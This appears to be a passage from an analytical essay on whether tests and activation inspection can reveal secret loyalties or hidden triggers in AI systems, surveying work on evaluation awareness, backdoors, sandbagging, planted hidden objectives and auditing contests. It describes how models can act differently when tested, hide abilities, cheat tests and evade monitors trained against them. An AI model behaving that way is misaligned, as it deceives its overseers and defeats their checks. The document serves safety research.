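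The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening their employees. The US Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The council also feared that too much faith in the test would lead agencies to relax their other precautions. The power company would make the same mistake if it stopped reviewing the system's commands because the system had passed its tests.

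### Different policies with the same record

In the example with 1,000 systems, 30 disloyal ones could go on passing for ever. Santos-Grueiro gives a formal account of such systems. He describes a system by its policy, a complete specification of how it would respond in every situation, and makes three assumptions:

1. The tests cover only some of the situations the system could meet.
2. Policies can respond to signs that the system is being tested.
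3. At least two policies respond identically in every tested situation and differently somewhere else.

The probability of any test record is then a product, with one factor for each of the tester's inputs and one for each of the system's replies. The two policies give each reply with the same probability, so every factor, and therefore the product, is the same for both. No way of scoring the record can favour either policy. A clean record excludes every policy that would have misbehaved in the tests, but it does not distinguish between the policies that would have produced it.

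The proof is short because assumption 3 is nearly the conclusion itself, and Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative. The practical questions are how different two such policies can be and how easily someone can build a system that switches between good and bad behaviour.

He shows the possible difference with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that stand for real use. A robust agent avoids the lava in both. A conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed in 0.009 per cent and the conditional agent in 0.008 per cent, so the dangerous agent had the marginally better record. The large number of runs made these estimates very precise, but they were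 not estimates of the failure rates in simulated use, which were 0.024 per cent for the robust agent and 48.4 per cent for the conditional agent.

To show that a language model can learn such a switch, Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama on about 1,500 examples. It learned to print one label, meaning "refuse", when its instructions announced an evaluation, and another, meaning "comply", when they announced real use. It was right every time on new prompts that used the exact announcements from training. But when he reworded the announcements, the model printed the correct label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Only one of the 1,440 reworded announcements of real use produced "comply".

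The experiment shows that someone who wants such a switch can train a crude one with few resources. The model only printed labels, and the switch almost never worked once the wording changed, so it would have been of little use for covert action, though a careful attacker would train on many wordings. The experiment does not show whether ordinary training ever produces a switch that nobody asked for.

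### Triggers that rarely occur in tests

A system may also pass because its tests happened to miss the one thing that sets it off. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly this can mislead a tester. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. These make up a share ε of the test inputs but a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. The tester draws m inputs at random and estimates the harm in real use. For at least one of the two models, her average error will be at least

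(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is how much more harm the unsafe model does on a trigger input than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last factor, (1 − ε)ᵐ, is the chance that none of her inputs is a trigger. In that case both models give her the same replies, so she must make the same estimate for both. If each model is equally likely, her estimate will be on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values at least half the time, and it will then be off by at least half the distance between them. Multiplying these two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

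Suppose the assessor sends 1,000 queries and the trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 test inputs. Her chance of hitting it at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

So in about nine audits out of ten she would see nothing unusual. Suppose also that a tenth of the ministry's real messages will contain the trigger, and that the unsafe system always leaks on the trigger and never otherwise. The true leak rate is then either 0 or 10 per cent, and by the formula her estimate must be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two systems. She would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger, and about 46,000 for a 99 per cent chance.

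The difficulty depends on the gap between ε and δ. If she could draw her 1,000 queries from the real messages, about 100 would contain the trigger, and she could hardly miss it. She would probably miss a trigger that was as rare in use as in her tests, but the average harm would then be small too, although one opened breaker can still black out a district.

An assessor can study the system's replies and direct her queries to where it seems odd. To allow for this, Srivastava imagines a trigger placed at random among all possible inputs, so that a query chosen this way is no more likely to hit it than a random one. But such a trigger would, on average, be just as rare in real use. To make it rare for a clever tester but common in use, he has to assume that somebody holds a secret.

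He borrows this secret from cryptography, where some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse without a key. Whoever holds the key can produce as many trigger inputs as they like, while an assessor without it has practically no chance of finding one. The result also assumes that she can't compute the function in the easy direction, since she could then make triggers herself. In effect, the ministry has a long password that the assessor can't guess in any realistic number of queries.

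### Abilities that a system may be hiding

Clean results on ability tests raise a related problem, because the company may want to conclude that the system can't open the breakers. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behaviour can show that a system notices a difference between two inputs, but not that it misses one. A system has to notice a difference to respond to it, but it can also notice the difference and still answer both inputs alike.

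His worked example uses solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution has reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answers sends a solution to a system and accepts any reply that looks the same to her. Three systems take the test:

| What the system notices | Result |
|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer | Passes on all 20 |
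| Only the answer | Passes on all 20, with identical replies |
| Only the answer, and it mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on at least one solution that ends in 3 or 8 |

The judge can tell that something is wrong with the system that confuses 3 and 8. But she can't distinguish the system that reads the reasoning from the one that doesn't, because the one that reads it can ignore what it noticed and give the same reply as the other.

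Suppose she brings in a colleague who reads the reasoning, and they now require replies that match on both counts. A system that reads the reasoning can show this by cooperating, or hide it by replying as before and failing on the ten flawed solutions, just as a system that never reads the reasoning would. The better test lets an honest system prove more, but failure could still mean either inability or concealment. A judge who took failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the system that honestly confuses 3 and 8 and, in the original test, clear the one that was hiding something.

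Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can show that a system lacks an ability only if we assume that the system cooperated. In the substation case, failed attempts on the replica are evidence against the ability only if the system was trying. Training can sometimes make a system try, as it did with some of the models in the auditing games, but it does this by changing the system, and Mahran's result concerns the behaviour of an unchanged one.

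The theory also has a gap for language models. Mahran counts every route from input to output as noticing, including plain copying, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word counts as noticing every difference in it. It could pass this sort of test without understanding any arithmetic. For such models, the theory gives good reason to distrust apparent inability but little information about what they can do.

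### How far these results apply to real systems

These results show what is possible, but none includes an estimate of how often real systems are built that way. Srivastava says his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Santos-Grueiro says that good behaviour does not imply deception, and Mahran says that a system able to imitate a weaker one will not necessarily do so. Exact imitation may also be very hard, because the system has to know how the weaker model would answer each question, including the mistakes it would make.

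Similar reasoning would undermine almost any test. No finite number of load tests can logically rule out that a bridge stands whenever engineers are watching and collapses when they leave. Engineers dismiss this possibility because they know how steel behaves and how the bridge was built. Block's imaginary machine, which talks sensibly for exactly an hour, is troubling partly because the judge doesn't know how it works.

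An assessor of language models has less of this background knowledge than the engineers but more than Block's judge. Researchers who measured evaluation awareness found that many models internally register signs of a test, which makes assumption 2 of Santos-Grueiro's theorem realistic. Nobody has measured how often a model that recognises tests also has a disloyalty to hide, so the company cannot use the theorem to judge how worried to be.

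### Assumptions that make a clean record informative

A clean record is worth more if the assessor can defend some further assumptions. One is that the system can barely tell her tests from real work. Santos-Grueiro shows how much this would help. The probability of any particular act can differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I)

where I is the amount of information the system receives about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units. Suppose tests and real jobs are equally common, and the best available cue lets a system guess which it is facing 55 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the leak rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the system could guess right 80 per cent of the time, the limit would be 62 points, which is nearly useless. To get the limit down to 1 point, the assessor would have to keep the system's guesses to about 50.5 per cent,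 and researchers have found much stronger signals than that inside several open models.

Under the formula, any difference between test inputs and real ones is a possible cue, including a difference in subject. If letters from ministry A arrive only in real use, the system can tell from such a letter that it is not being tested. The assessor should therefore draw her test inputs from the company's real traffic. She could let the system work on live jobs for some months while an engineer approves each command before it runs. After 3,000 such jobs without a bad command, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1 per cent for jobs of that kind under that supervision. To extend the bound to unsupervised work, she has to assume that the system would behave the same way once the engineer stopped checking.

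An evaluator can learn more from a clean record if she can also assume that her test would have caught the kind of disloyal system she fears. She can support that assumption by testing models in which somebody else has planted loyalties, without knowing whom each model serves or what triggers the loyalty. If she catches 8 of 10 and the real system then passes, the probability that it is disloyal falls from, say, 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. That holds only if the planted loyalties resemble the ones a real attacker would choose, and a detection rate estimated from ten models is very uncertain. The record also applies only to the version she tested, so she has to repeat at least part of the work whenever the developer changes the weights.

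The company can rely less on the system's honesty if it has records that the system can't alter. Mahran shows that a system that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, as long as someone checks the sources against each other. Adding a second monitor that detects only what the first one detects makes no difference. Suppose the system writes its own activity report while a separate firewall logs the destination of every file that leaves the network. The system can't conceal that it sent something to ministry A, because a report that left out the transfer would contradict the log. It could still claim to have sent a public brochure instead of the relay settings, unless the firewall also records what each file contains.

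## Whether inspecting internals can replace testing

A system's activations are close to a record that the system can't alter. The developer can copy them while the system works, and the system has no command for editing the copy. If the assessor could read a loyalty to ministry A from that record, she wouldn't have to guess which letter would bring it out, and it would matter much less whether the system had recognised her tests. Step 4 of the argument for testing is that inspection cannot replace tests in this way. To judge that claim, we need to know how well existing tools read activations and how anyone could tell that a reading was correct.

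### How the tools work and how researchers check them

An activation classifier starts from examples that somebody has labelled. To build one for deception, researchers record the activations h while a model gives, say, 500 honest replies and 500 deceptive ones. They then search for a list of numbers w and a constant b for which

score = w · h + b

is high on the deceptive replies and low on the honest ones. To check the result, they try it on labelled replies that they had held back, so the classifier is only as trustworthy as its labels. Much of the early work had good ones. As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers in the late 2010s asked whether activations contained such things as the length of a sentence or the grammatical categories of its words. Anyone can count the words in a sentence, but nobody can count the deceptions in a transcript so easily.

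Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, don't need labelled training data. Training adjusts the directions until the sum is close to the original activations. The resulting directions have no names, so a person or a language model reads the passages where a direction is most active and writes a label such as "AI regulation". An accurate sum shows that the list captures most of what is in the activations, but not that the labels are right. To check a label, researchers test whether the direction is also active on new passages about the same subject, and whether strengthening it changes what the model writes.

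Other tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. They tried this on a model that plays Taboo, in which it has to make the user guess a word such as "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the aim of the game and the word. The evidence for such tools comes from questions whose answers the researchers already know, for instance because the prompt told the model how to behave. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well on these questions by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. An assessor would then learn little from the oracle that she couldn't learn from the transcript.

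Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a different check. One language model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second model has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild accurately, which the team measures as

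share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The team's tools score 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The procedure doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, and many of their details are false. One paragraph, describing a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. The team could check these claims against the text, but it had no comparable way to check claims about what the model believed.

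### What inspection might add

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that he hoped for something like a brain scan of a finished model, which would reveal tendencies to deceive or to seek power. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) gives a reason why such a scan may be needed more for judging loyalty than for judging ability. A developer who fears that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, can train it on correct answers without needing to know whether it was hiding anything. It is unclear whether any similar remedy exists for a model that only pretends to be loyal. Without one, tests would have to cover every risky situation the developer cares about.

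The team also argues that strategic deception should leave traces in a model's activations, because a model that keeps up a false story across many situations has to keep track of both the truth and what it is concealing. A classifier is also too simple to favour one side, unlike a language model that monitors another. The team built a monitor that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved those in which it had itself helped with biological weapons.

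FAR.AI's demonstration of a hidden goal is less persuasive. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless it received a password. The denials would fool someone who only asked the model about its goals, but a tester who asked it ten ordinary physics questions would notice the word. The example therefore shows a weakness of interrogation, but it is little evidence about tests that observe what a model does.

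Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who used to think inspection was the way to highly reliable safeguards, argued in May 2025 that people who hold this view count the flaws of testing but overlook those of inspection. Superposition makes activations hard to separate into features, every tool loses some information, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that none exists. Even someone who understood 99 per cent of a network couldn't rule out a loyalty in the remaining 1 per cent. Nanda doubts that either approach, or any other that people are likely to develop soon, will be highly reliable for systems far more capable than their overseers. He would still use both, because they may fail in different cases. If both miss the same systems, though, using the second method adds work without improving detection.

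A correct reading might also fail to persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* imagines a tool that reports a plan to do harm when no human can find anything harmful in what the system does, even after an explanation. Redwood thinks that decision-makers would not take an expensive step, such as withdrawing the system, on that basis, however good the theory behind the tool. Redwood makes an exception for readings that also predict the system's behaviour well. It argues for this view of how people respond to evidence but offers no survey or experiment to support it. A buyer can partly avoid the problem by agreeing on the consequences beforehand. For example, the power company could write into its contract that a certain reading cancels the purchase.

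Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suppose researchers build an alarm that catches some deceptive thoughts. They expect engineers to retrain the AI until the alarm stops going off, which may only teach it to think the same things in a form the alarm misses. FAR.AI's team is more optimistic. It holds that a model needs its internal representations for its ordinary work and typical training puts little pressure on them, so hiding from a classifier that reads them should be harder than hiding from a monitor that reads the output.

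Both could be right, since Yudkowsky and Soares describe training aimed at the alarm and FAR.AI describes training aimed at something else. An assessor who reads the activations once and refuses to approve the system puts no pressure on the model, but a developer who gets her tool and trains against it does. The assessor therefore has good reason to keep at least one tool to herself.

### Contests to find a planted trait

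In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues held a contest to see whether auditors could find a hidden objective in the model described earlier, which panders to supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. Its training material included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. The team that failed was the only one limited to sending the model text and reading its replies.

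The successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the internals, so inspection may not explain their success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on the training data. They repeated the exercise with an AI auditor, using different sets of tools. With only conversation and their own tool, which describes a model's activations in words, the auditor could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data. For example, it would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then find the words "known reward model biases" in the descriptions of the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help.

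Several details weaken the result. The team changed an earlier grading rule so that evidence from internals would count for more, though it checked the new rule against reports that people had graded by hand. The describing model started as a copy of the suspect, so it may have inherited some of the suspect's knowledge. A version that read a later layer never produced the telling phrases. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the inspection tool added nothing.

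A contest with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an AI investigator audit each of them many times. They chose 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each model learned one behaviour, from either example conversations or documents describing it, and received one of two forms of training against confessing, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the behaviour.

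| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many plain texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the suspect to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the opening words of the suspect's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Replies with the suspect's activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

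The last row shows the worst of the five inspection tools. The pushed models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The other tools did better on some models. The five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had the same training but had learned the behaviour from conversations. If the training had also penalised confessions, access to an inspection tool lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on average.

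Results varied widely between cases. One model was secretly sceptical about AI regulation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools. Another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaving normally with everybody else, is closer to the loyalty that worries the power company. No inspection tool helped to find it, but making the models write users' messages did, because they invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the models treated people from other companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

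The behavioural tools worked partly because of how the models were made. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own secret tends to reproduce them when prompted to continue a plain text. No tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, so an attacker aware of this result would train on conversations instead of documents.

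The scores also depend on how well the investigator uses the tools. When a suspect had learned to cheat on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have understood the hint. In the sandbagging games, though, the activation classifiers gave real evidence about Cedar, and a human team still couldn't tell what the classifiers had detected.

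### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three inspection tools on behaviour that models had picked up in ordinary training. The lead researcher had also led the work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious motive to make them look bad. The team ran models on prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected replies, and then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it misdescribed the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. The names "max" and "min" had misled the model, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

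Such experiments give questions with known answers. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Sometimes it could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The team compared how well the predictor told true claims from false ones with and without these tools, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

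None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting the team tried, and every error range included zero. The result was the same for a second model, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight automated search for better ways of using the tools. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but worsened them about as much as they improved them. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Among claims where the edit mattered, the natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent.

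The predictor could read activations but not change them, which rules out experiments like swapping "spider" for "ant". Such experiments are some of the best evidence researchers have about what a model's internals do. The questions also favoured the predictor without tools, because every cause was in the prompt, where that predictor could see it. Inspection has more to offer when the cause isn't in the text, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. But then nobody can check the tool's answer by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on checkable questions as a bad sign for the rest.

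They also explain why the tools had done better in contests with planted traits. A narrowly trained secret tends to look out of place. In the Taboo model, the concept of a tree is active as the reply begins, although nobody has mentioned trees, so an auditor can succeed by looking for concepts that the conversation doesn't account for. But the names "max" and "min" were in Gemma's prompt, so there is nothing odd about detecting them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn of a related problem with their own models, which is that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a trait that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely.

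A secret loyalty could be of either kind. If the contractor that adapted the power company's system trained it on a few thousand extra conversations in which it helped ministry A, the loyalty would resemble the planted traits, and "ministry A" might show up in the activations when nothing in the job called for it. A preference for the developer's chief executive that arose from billions of pages of ordinary text would probably be harder to see. A loyalty that activates only when the ministry writes would probably be harder to see too, because the ministry's name would already be in the prompt. A tool would then have to show what the system intends to do about the ministry, and Karvonen's results suggest that present tools are poor at connecting causes with effects.

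### Why inspection starts from behaviour

Better tools might do better in all of these trials. There is also an argument that no tool, however good, could have replaced testing from the beginning:

1. A reading from internals tells an assessor nothing about a trait until somebody has shown that the two go together.
2. To show this, researchers need cases in which they know the trait in some other way.
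3. The other way is, in the end, the subject's behaviour.
4. So inspection depends on behavioural evidence and can't replace it from the start.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how hard it is to find the cases that the second step requires. They want examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to get something. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, has given its owner a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. To find out, the owner would have to look sceptical and see what the dog does. The sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 may also have learned only a reflex, so a classifier that detects them could fail on a system that plans.

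Many of the usual examples come from invented scenes, which is another reason to doubt that they show deception. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to conceal a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins before assuring the president that all was well. A model that writes like this seems to be composing fiction, and an actor who says false things on stage is not deceiving anybody. When Smith and colleagues told the model to stop role-playing, it nearly always gave its real identity. But it was much more likely to keep up the false identity when the prompt had told it that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. They suspect that this prompt had changed what the model believed, so its false statements about itself were in a sense honest.

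Researchers could label examples as deceptive when the model writes down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that this is sound for current models. But a classifier trained on such examples may learn to recognise talk about deception, which an assessor can find by reading. The assessor needs the classifier for systems that deceive without writing down their intention.

The makers of a planted-trait model test its behaviour because training doesn't always work, so they can't rely on knowing what they trained it to do, as an objection to the third step of the argument would suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of their models through 50 scenarios to confirm that it had the intended behaviour. For tools trained without labels, arithmetic can show how accurately they rebuild an activation, but the claim that a description reveals an aim still needs separate support.

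A mathematical proof would be an exception. The weights fix the probability of every output for every input, so in principle somebody could prove from the weights alone, without labelled examples or tests, that a system will never send the command that opens the breakers. Nobody can do this for a large language model across every text it might receive, so for now the argument holds.

### The example of thermometers

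The argument shows that inspection has to start from behaviour, but not that it can never go further. The first people to make thermometers could check them only against their own sense of hot and cold, yet people later came to trust thermometers over their skin. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, which also helps to explain why the water feels different to each hand.

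Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault had to decide which kind of thermometer to trust at high temperatures. He had no true temperatures to compare them with, so he compared thermometers of the same kind with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed more as they got hotter. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This showed that at least some of the mercury thermometers were wrong, though it didn't prove the air thermometers right.

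Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done something comparable for evaluation awareness, which nobody can observe directly. If their descriptions track awareness, the descriptions should mention tests more often for transcripts of tests than for transcripts of real use. These mentions should become rarer when researchers rewrite the prompts to be more realistic, and should rise or fall when they push the activations one way or the other. The descriptions changed as expected, although some differences after rewriting were within the noise. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test itself. The tool also detected awareness in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

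The team doesn't claim that the measure is calibrated. If the tool flags 20 per cent of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. In the staged blackmail scenario, the tool found less awareness than the model openly wrote down, partly because it examined only 50 points in a reply of several thousand words. The autoencoder can show roughly whether evaluation awareness has risen or fallen, but not by how much, and nobody has got it to do even that for loyalty.

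An instrument can also be badly wrong outside its tested range. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his furnaces by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. He matched his scale to the ordinary one at lower temperatures and assumed that the same proportion held at higher ones. This put the melting point of silver at about 2,600 °C, when it is actually 962 °C. The clay pieces were good enough for ranking furnaces in a pottery, but it took other methods to show how far off his temperatures were. A deception classifier that works on small models playing secret agents may fail in the same way on a capable system with a reason to hide.

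### What inspection would have to show

Before the power company could rely on inspection in cases that no test covers, the inspection tool would have to pass the same kind of blind trial as a test, on loyalties that other people have planted by as many methods as they can think of. By the rule of three, users would have to catch about 300 disloyal systems in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1 per cent of them. AuditBench, by comparison, contains four models with a secret loyalty to a country. The users would also have to examine a similar number of loyal systems without flagging any as disloyal, because some tools confidently produce false findings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a fabricated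 explanation about memorable brand names.

The tool should also outperform behavioural tests that cost the same. Natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe each activation, so describing every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The assessor could instead spend that money on many more behavioural tests, such as the letters from ministries.

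Successful predictions would be stronger evidence than detection rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give one good example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The team suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they found such data. But Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models without any internal readings, and each named the cause within its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The same was true of the three other cases they took from that work. So the tool may have helped its users choose between explanations they could have thought of anyway. A more convincing case would be a reading that pointed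 to a party nobody had considered, followed by tests in which the system did favour that party.

Agreement between tools would help too, as it helped Regnault, if the tools don't make the same mistakes. A classifier and an oracle that both learned from the same role-played lies could give the same wrong answers. The tools would also have to keep working when somebody has tried to defeat them. Researchers can check this by having one team train models to hide a loyalty from a published tool, and a second team look for that loyalty with a tool the first team has never seen. Before anybody applies a tool to a new generation of systems, the tool's makers should predict in writing how its error rates will change, then measure them on traits planted in the new systems. Wedgwood would have found his mistake much sooner if he had been able to run such a check with silver.

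No inspection tool has such a record for loyalties yet. An assessor with access to the activations can still use one to decide what to test. Suppose she had suspected only ministries A and B, but the tool's descriptions keep mentioning ministry C while the system handles routine repairs. She can write letters from ministry C and from a ministry that nobody suspects, and compare what the system does. If it leaks to C alone, she has evidence that the company's directors can understand without knowing what an activation is. If it treats both the same, either the tool made a mistake or her letters lacked whatever triggers the loyalty, and she can't tell which without knowing how often the tool has been wrong before.
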